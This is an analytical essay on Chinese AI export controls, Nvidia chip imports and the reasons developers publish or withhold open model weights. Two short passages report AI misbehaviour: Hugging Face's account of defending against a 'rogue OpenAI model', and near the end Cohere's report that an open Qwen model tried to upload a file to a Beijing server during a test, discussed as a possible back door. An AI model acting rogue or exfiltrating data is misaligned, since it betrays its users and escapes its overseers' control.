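Chinese officials explain the draft as a safety measure. In Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, a ministry spokesperson says that some of the controlled technologies could be used to attack critical infrastructure, that they could threaten national security if non-state actors or malicious entities acquired them, and that AI must remain under human control. Chinese analysts gave the same newspaper a different reason in *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), saying that China used to rely on imported technology but now exports its own and has to keep its core technology from leaking abroad. The safety argument is a good explanation for controlling software that writes malicious code, but the analysts' argument better explains why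 the list includes memory chip design.

The draft is unlikely to be simply retaliation against Washington. It came out a month before the American rule on remote computing. In late November, China also extended its suspension of controls on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States, though only by two months, according to Global Times' *China to continue suspending export control of dual-use items* (2026). Restricting those minerals would have hurt American manufacturers much sooner than the draft would. Retaliation may be a larger part of why China will require licences to export certain robots and their software from 29 December. UA.News' *China to restrict exports of robots and components from December 29* (2026) notes that the United States had banned several kinds of foreign robot in July.

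### Nvidia chips waiting in Hong Kong

Chinese companies wanted the H20. In July 2025, after Washington promised to allow sales again, Nvidia ordered 300,000 more H20s from its manufacturer, even though it already had at least 600,000 in stock, according to Ferreira's *TSMC Secures 300,000 H20 AI Chip Order*. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain possible security risks in the chip, citing American proposals to build tracking into exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors, but regulators then discouraged companies from buying the chips.

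Chinese officials were slower to decide about the H200. In December 2025 they feared that access to the chip would hold back the domestic chip industry, and they considered requiring buyers to purchase some Chinese chips with each order, according to ServerNews' *Потребность китайских компаний в H200 в несколько раз выше запасов NVIDIA*. ByteDance alone planned to spend about $14 billion on Nvidia chips in 2026 if the government allowed it.

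By November 2026, about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, according to two people cited in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. At $27,000 each, they were worth about $16 billion. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, a small share of what the US had approved. Alibaba alone had US permission for 75,000. On the unofficial market, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan ($900,000), about three times its price a year earlier.

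CNA cites a July report in The Information that officials would let companies buy a limited number of H200s to train models, but wanted them to run the finished models on Chinese processors. The total might be fewer than 200,000 chips, less than a tenth of what companies had ordered. This arrangement lets companies use American chips for training, which Chinese chips do worst, and reserves the easier work of running models for Chinese suppliers.

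The same reasoning may explain why officials discouraged purchases of the H20, even though it was the weaker chip. The H20 was mainly useful for running models, so it competed directly with Chinese chips in the market officials wanted to protect. The American Commerce Secretary's remark about getting Chinese developers "addicted" gave officials another reason to be wary.

Security fears explain less of Beijing's policy. Officials who thought Nvidia's chips could spy on their users would have had little reason to let the largest internet companies train models on them, though they might still have kept the chips out of government computers. Neither explanation fits neatly with an October Reuters report that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million of a less powerful Nvidia graphics card, with a combined list price above $35 billion. The orders don't guarantee that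 Beijing will allow the imports, but if it does, it will be accepting much of the dependence it says it wants to avoid.

### Self-reliance, Xi, the ministries and autocracy

The strategic account fits most of this evidence. Beijing restricts exports of AI where Chinese companies are close to the lead, and restricts imports where foreign competition could stop them from catching up. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes a related cycle in which the leadership favours growth when it feels technologically weak and tightens control when it feels strong. The new controls on models fit that cycle, but the chip policy doesn't, because China is still behind in chips and its officials tightened control anyway. However, the paper mainly explains how Beijing regulates AI at home, and protecting a weak industry from imports is a common way of trying to strengthen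 it.

The commercial account is wrong if it means that large companies get what they want, because ByteDance and Alibaba wanted far more chips than they received. It might be right if Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers lobbied for the restrictions. These companies gain from the restrictions, but there is no good evidence of what they asked for.

Xi's own views are consistent with the policy. In a 2020 speech that ChinaTalk quotes, before his government refused the H20 or blocked the sale of Manus, he said that protecting intellectual property affects national security and that only strict protection can safeguard the core technologies China has developed itself. But nobody has shown that his advisers disagreed with him or that another leader would have decided differently. He was also in power throughout, so his beliefs alone cannot explain why officials discouraged the H20 in 2025 and then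 allowed some H200s in 2026.

The theory that an agency's position follows from its role is harder to test in Beijing than in Washington. Each Chinese agency's public reasons match its job. The Cyberspace Administration raised concerns about security flaws, and the Commerce Ministry presented its export controls as limited and good for cooperation. But the Industry Ministry is responsible for both the chipmakers that want protection and many of the companies that want Nvidia's chips, so its role does not predict which side it will take.

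There is no solid evidence that any of these bodies disagreed about the chips, the models or Manus. The Commerce Ministry began the Manus review and the NDRC issued the final order, which could reflect a disagreement but looks more like a division of labour. Both also attended the same meetings about foreign access to models. China's top leaders face a tension between growth and control too. On the day the draft catalogue came out, Premier Li Qiang chaired a cabinet meeting that called for both wider use of AI and firm safety limits, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国国常会：加强风险研判评估 守牢AI安全底线*. An official can therefore argue for either goal without departing from policy.

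China's autocracy explains its government's methods better than its goals. The same one-party state let its companies buy about a million H20 chips in 2024, and democracies also keep out foreign technology, as the American law against TikTok shows. But Chinese companies have much less room to resist their government. Anthropic publicly attacked the American order within hours of receiving it. After Manus lost a $2 billion sale, it told its users that it had to comply with "regulatory requirements in specific parts of the world" and did not name China.

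### Why Beijing looks more strategic than Washington

Outsiders know far more about how Washington makes decisions than about how Beijing does. Congress published the H200 licensing records and questioned Jensen Huang under oath, and someone familiar with Marco Rubio's memo described it to the *Washington Post*. The *Hindustan Times* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the H200 decision on television as "the great American technologist talking to the great businessman president".

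We have no comparable record of who decided what about the chips in Hong Kong. The Industry Ministry and the NDRC didn't reply to Reuters' questions about them. Reuters' sources could describe the number of chips and the import rules, but not an argument between ministers. In 2020, CSET's translator had so little evidence that they took the mere fact that Xinhua published Cui's interview as a sign that the leadership was moving towards blocking the TikTok sale.

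This difference biases any comparison. Accounts of American policy describe personalities and feuds because people leak them. In China, outsiders mainly see finished decisions and the official reasons for them, which makes the government look like a single, patient strategist. Chinese officials may have quarreled among themselves, as Lutnick and Scott Bessent did over Megaspeed, and the long hesitation over the H200 would be consistent with that.

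Judged by their public actions, neither government looks especially steady. Washington reversed itself on the H20 within months, and Beijing discouraged the H20 but later allowed some H200s in. Someone who read only Trump's announcement of the H200 sales might have thought he had a careful plan to contain Huawei.

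## Why developers publish or withhold model weights

Beijing's draft export controls cover open-weight releases because Chinese companies make so many of them. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai have let anyone download models that are within months of the best American ones. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to their best models but don't release the weights. Based on political systems alone, one would expect the opposite, since autocracies usually control information more tightly than democracies do.

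Both countries have exceptions, and some companies have done both.

| Developer | Model | Date | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (US) | gpt-oss | August 2025 | Published |
| Alibaba (China) | Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | Withheld |
| Meta (US) | Muse Spark | April 2026 | Withheld |
| DeepSeek (China) | V4 Pro | Spring 2026 | Published |
| Z.ai (China) | GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | Published |
| Moonshot AI (China) | Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Published |
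| Meta (US) | Muse Glimmer | August 2026 | Published |
| Alibaba (China) | Qwen4-Max | November 2026 | Withheld |

OpenAI's gpt-oss was its first open-weight language model since GPT-2 in 2019, and it was weaker than GPT-5, which the company released two days later. The ATOM Project, which campaigns for American open models, found in November 2025 that the United States and China each had about twenty laboratories releasing good open models, but that many of the American laboratories published smaller models under stricter licences. The two countries therefore differ less in how many developers publish weights than in whether those developers publish their best models. Mistral, the French developer of Mistral Large 4, also publishes weights. The National Law Review calls it the only laboratory outside the United States and China that observers consistently describe as near the frontier.

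### How good the open models are, and who uses them

The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, found in May 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. In July it judged GLM-5.2 comparable overall to an American model released about six months earlier. Kimi K3 then ranked first on a major coding leaderboard, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, but did far worse than the best closed models in British and American tests of browser hacking. The gap therefore depends on the task. A six-month lag matters far more to a company looking for unknown flaws in its software than to one answering customers' emails.

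Hindustan Times' *Anthropic, Nvidia and Big AI* cites a figure from Stanford University's AI Index that sounds much smaller, a 2.7 percent gap between the best American and Chinese models. That gap is in test performance, which does not convert directly into months, and it compares countries rather than open and closed models. A comparison limited to models on general sale would also leave out any that developers withhold, as Anthropic did with Mythos.

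Zhang (2026), in *Alibaba's open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot*, reports download figures from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Alibaba's Qwen models had more than 3 billion downloads in six months, compared with 418 million for Google's open models and 227 million for Meta's. These figures are easy to misread because one user can account for thousands of downloads. Automated systems often download the same file repeatedly, and Alibaba has published more than 460 Qwen models.

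The three most used models on OpenRouter in October 2026 were all Chinese, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. OpenRouter measures use in tokens rather than money, which favours cheap models, and its customers tend to like switching between suppliers. Its figures leave out, for example, a bank that buys directly from Anthropic and a company that runs Qwen on its own computers, so they could overstate or understate the use of Chinese models.

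A partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz estimated that, of the companies that pitched to the firm and used open models, about 80 percent used Chinese ones, according to Thorbecke's *Why China can't quit 'open' AI*. *The open-source runway* (Jordamøn, 2026) exaggerates this popular statistic to 80 percent of all American startups, which would include the many that use only closed models.

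### What a company gains by giving a model away

Training a leading model is very expensive, but copying its weights costs almost nothing. A developer that keeps the weights private can charge more than the cost of running the model. Once it publishes them, any company with enough chips can sell access to the same model, and competition pushes the price down towards the cost of the computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic depend on the margin above that cost, so they would lose a lot by publishing their best models.

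A challenger has much less to lose than the leader from publishing its model weights. Few customers will pay an unknown company for the third-best model, but many will try it if it's free. Publishing brings the challenger attention, users and outside engineers who build on its work. It also hurts the leader, who has to justify charging for a model that is only slightly better. Thorbecke argues that Chinese laboratories used free models to weaken the advantage American companies were trying to gain by spending heavily on data centres.

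Chip makers benefit from free models, whoever develops them, because customers still need chips to run them. If only a few companies had good models, Nvidia would depend on a few powerful customers, some of which design their own chips. Open weights let thousands of other companies buy or rent chips and run models themselves. The Standard calls open-weight models a major source of growth for Nvidia. Nvidia publishes its own Nemotron models, agreed in August 2026 to buy Hugging Face, and has invested in Reflection AI, an American developer that released its first open-weight model in October. Nvidia also benefits from the spread of Chinese models if they run on its chips. Jensen Huang said in July that American companies should be "absolutely" free to use Chinese models and that wider use of any capable model increases demand for Nvidia's chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia CEO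 Jensen Huang's Debut X Post*.

A cloud company can use a free model to attract customers for its computing power. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, argued that developers who ran small Qwen models on their own machines would also need cloud computing when they turned their experiments into products. By April 2026, Alibaba's revenue from AI-related cloud products had grown at triple-digit rates for nine straight quarters. Open weights can't account for all of that growth, since demand for AI was rising at nearly every cloud company.

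The cloud argument is also incomplete because customers can run Alibaba's model on another company's cloud. Airbnb uses Qwen in its customer service but says it runs its Chinese models only through approved service providers in the United States. Those providers get the hosting fees. A government report that Jordamøn cites warned that open models lock users into Chinese cloud infrastructure, but Airbnb's arrangement shows how a foreign customer can avoid this.

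### Chinese developers that keep their best models

If developers publish mainly because they are behind, they should publish less as they catch up or begin to need the revenue. Alibaba has moved in that direction, though not steadily. In September 2025 it withheld the weights of Qwen3-Max. Jordamøn calls Qwen3-Max Alibaba's first major model to launch without open weights, but The Decoder's *Alibaba launches Qwen3-Max, its largest and most capable AI model to date* noted at the time that many other Qwen models were closed too. In April 2026 Alibaba released three more closed models within three days and said it would keep publishing "developer-friendly sizes".

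Z.ai also withheld a model that spring, GLM-5-Turbo. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* says the companies are withholding models because they need money. By its count, Gulf investors had put about $15 billion into Anthropic and OpenAI but only about $100 million into the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai). The Chinese government had spent heavily on chips but had only begun to support laboratories.

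Yet Z.ai published GLM-5.2 two months later, and in August Alibaba promised to publish its new flagship, Qwen3.8-Max, within a week, according to Zhang (2026), in *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models*. Competition from other open models may explain why the companies wavered. If Moonshot gives away a model that is nearly as good as a closed one, the closed model earns little, and the company that charges for it also loses its reputation with developers.

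On 16 November Alibaba released its next flagship, Qwen4-Max, without open weights. Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, presents this as a departure from earlier Qwen flagships, but Qwen3-Max was also closed. Qwen4-Max costs foreign users $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens, a quarter less than Alibaba first charged them for Qwen3.8-Max. So Alibaba does not seem to have closed the model to raise its price, at least not yet. But keeping the model closed still gives Alibaba all the revenue from hosting it, including whatever an American cloud company would have earned from a customer like Airbnb.

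Safety may also have played a part. Alibaba removed training data that would have improved the model's ability to attack computers, and trained it not to help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals* links Alibaba's new security measures to a series of incidents that had raised concern about open-weight models, and says smaller versions of Qwen4 will be available soon. Beijing's draft rules may also have influenced the decision, because they would require a licence for new open releases above two trillion parameters, and Qwen4-Max has 2.4 trillion. However, neither the incidents nor the draft can explain why Alibaba withheld Qwen3-Max a year earlier.

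Developers who depend on free models can lose access to new versions, even though nobody can take back the weights they already have. Alibaba released the weights of two versions of its video model, Wan, which people downloaded more than 30 million times. It then offered version 2.5 only through its own cloud. More than a hundred developers supported a public request for the weights, but Alibaba had not released them by April 2026. Alibaba has less power over these developers than an American company has over users of a hosted model, because the old versions keep working. But the field moves so fast that an old version soon loses much of its value.

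### Founders and their convictions

Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, explained why the company publishes its models in a 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr. He said that a closed model gives a company only a temporary advantage, that DeepSeek's real protection was what its staff had learned, and that publishing earns respect and attracts talented people. He said this before DeepSeek became famous, and the company has continued to publish its weights, while Alibaba has begun withholding weights. Both companies operate under the same government and face the same shortage of American chips, so Liang's convictions may well account for some of the difference.

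Liang's finances made it easier for him to act on his beliefs. He also founded the hedge fund that paid for DeepSeek's early work, so the company could go without revenue for longer than most of its competitors. It also has no large cloud business to protect. A founder with the same beliefs but impatient shareholders might have had to stop publishing model weights by now.

Amodei's beliefs and Anthropic's revenue are both reasons to keep Anthropic's weights closed, so it's hard to say which explains the decision. Meta is a better test of the leadership account because it changed course on publishing weights while Mark Zuckerberg remained in charge. He controls a majority of the votes at Meta, so its decisions are largely his.

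In a public letter in July 2024, Zuckerberg argued that open models were good for the world and for Meta, which was then publishing the weights of its Llama models. He complained that Apple's rules had limited what Meta could build for the iPhone, and he didn't want to depend on a competitor's AI in the same way. He also pointed out that Meta, unlike the closed developers, did not rely on selling access to models for its revenue. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it published. In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark but withheld its weights, and in August it published the weights of Muse Glimmer.

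Belief in openness alone cannot explain all of these decisions. By 2026, Meta had hired Alexandr Wang to run its AI work and was spending far more, and Qwen had overtaken Llama as the most downloaded family of models on Hugging Face. If Zuckerberg had published Llama partly to make it the standard that developers built on, there was less to gain once they had chosen Qwen. Much of the case for openness in his 2024 letter was about Meta's position, which also suggests that belief was not his only reason. He clearly had the power to change the policy, but another founder running the same company might have changed it too.

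### Beijing's encouragement and Washington's controls

Thorbecke says that the Chinese government approves of open models and that they have become central to its technology plans. ChinaTalk agrees that officials praise open models, but finds that they adopted the phrase "open source" after companies had some success with it, and that little money followed. The five-year plan that Beijing approved in March 2026 promises to promote open-source systems but does not connect them to AI. Official praise may still make companies reluctant to abandon openness publicly, which would help explain why Alibaba keeps releasing small models alongside closed large ones. But the praise was not an order, since Alibaba kept some of its best models closed without any visible penalty.

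Graylin and Rosenwasser put more weight on American policy. They argue that by denying China the best chips, Washington may have forced it to build cheaper models and then give them away. A company with few chips has to use them efficiently, which leads to cheaper models. A Chinese developer that is short of chips also cannot serve millions of foreign users from its own computers, but if it publishes the weights, users can run the model on their own chips. Foreign companies that would never send their data to a server in China may also be willing to run a Chinese model on their own machines.

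That is a plausible reason to publish, but companies that face no such controls have published too. Meta released Llama when it had as many chips as almost anyone, and Mistral could buy as many as it could afford. Graylin and Rosenwasser's argument also fits poorly with the timing of Alibaba's decision to withhold Qwen4-Max. Beijing was still keeping most of the approved American chips out of China, and a closed model needs more of the developer's own chips than an open one does. Controls probably made publishing more attractive to Chinese companies that already had commercial reasons to do it.

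### The letter against "premature restrictions"

American officials became more worried about Chinese open models after Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Four days before Huang published his reply, news outlets reported that the Trump administration was reviving a plan to ban Chinese models. On 24 July, Nvidia and 24 other organisations, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Palantir, released *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter asking policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models".

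The letter accepts that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them, and that modified copies are hard to trace. It argues that closed models are not safe either, because they can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. It also says that defenders of computer systems need models as capable as the attackers'. According to CNA's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models*, Hugging Face, one of the signatories, said it had just used a Chinese open model to defend itself against a rogue OpenAI model because the closed alternatives restricted cybersecurity work.

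The first list of signatories closely matches the commercial account. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* points out that none of them sold access to a closed frontier model, although Microsoft resells OpenAI's. Shepard (2026) notes that open models could help Nvidia sell more chips. But Google and OpenAI, which do sell access to closed frontier models, signed within days. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) lists more than 270 signatories as of 3 August, including Amazon and SpaceX. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory that declined to sign.

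Revenue alone does not explain who signed the letter, as it would have led OpenAI and Google to decline too. Signing required little of them, because the letter obliges nobody to publish anything and both companies already give away less capable models. Many of their customers had also signed. Their signatures are therefore weak evidence that they favour openness, but better evidence that Anthropic's refusal reflects something about Anthropic, since Amodei could have signed just as easily.

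He set out his reasons on 27 July in Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models*. He wrote that Anthropic had never called for a ban on open weights and that models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". He also opposed stopping American companies from using Chinese models, because terrorists and hostile governments would still use them. Such a ban would have removed some of Anthropic's cheapest competition, so his opposition to it is evidence against the accusation that he wanted to protect his sales.

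He disagreed with the letter about the biological risks of powerful models. A capable enough model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using materials that are easy to buy, while developing and distributing a vaccine would take years, even if many people had the model. Developers also have difficulty keeping safeguards on an open-weight model or monitoring how people use it. The letter's argument about defenders works better for software, where a company that finds a flaw can often repair it within days.

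Amodei therefore wants mandatory tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before release. He also wants the US government to stop sales of powerful chips to China and crack down on industrial-scale distillation. Open models would be harder to test than he suggests. Users can retrain the weights to remove the safeguards, so testers would have to judge what a model could do after someone had tried to remove them. Testing would also have to be global, as he admits. He thinks China might agree because biological weapons threaten it too.

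David Sacks mocked the idea of a regulator as "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences. According to Fortune (2026), he argued that models would wait in long queues for approval while China ignored the same rules. Graylin and Rosenwasser point out that China already requires a security assessment before a company offers a model to the public, and that more than 700 models had completed the filing by the end of 2025. But much of the Chinese system is designed to control content, so it does not show that Beijing would accept tests for biological risks.

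### American support and Chinese competition

The White House sided with Huang on American models. An official told Reuters in November that the administration's policy was "strong support" for open weights, and The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront* reports that officials value open-weight models as a cheaper and more dependable choice for startups. People familiar with the matter said this was partly why Trump and Vice President JD Vance wanted Huang back at Nvidia. Over the summer, the administration had also told developers that it would not include open-weight models in its voluntary safety tests.

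That exemption is hard to reconcile with the June order against Anthropic. Officials treated a flaw in Fable 5 as an emergency, although Anthropic could repair the model or switch it off, and then exempted open models, which nobody can recall. The best defence is that open models trail closed ones by several months, so tests of closed models give some warning of what open ones will soon be able to do. Officials would still need to decide how to respond before somebody published the weights.

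The administration was less friendly to Chinese models but did not ban them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that the administration could impose sanctions on Chinese companies that had stolen American technology through distillation. By November the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed a milder measure, which would require American companies that use Chinese models to say so on their websites. Three people described the proposal to Reuters as a way to discourage such use without angering industry or Beijing. It was unclear how much support the proposal had.

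Disclosure would embarrass some well-known companies. Anysphere built part of its coding tool Cursor on a Kimi model, DoorDash uses Kimi for some internal tasks, and a federal website used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations. Disclosure would be less useful for judging the danger, because a company can run published weights on American computers without sending any data to China. Representative John Moolenaar says that risks remain even then. In October the Canadian developer Cohere reported that an open Qwen model had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during an isolated test. Huang had earlier called many of the fears about hidden back doors "a misconception". Cohere competes with Alibaba and Huang sells the chips, so an independent laboratory should repeat the test before anyone relies on either's claims.

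Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, wanted to bar federal agencies and contractors from using Chinese open models and to give American developers of open models more access to computing power. If OpenAI and Anthropic keep their leading models closed to protect revenue, extra computing power will not persuade them to publish those models. It could help a challenger such as Reflection AI more, since it has fewer paying customers to lose.
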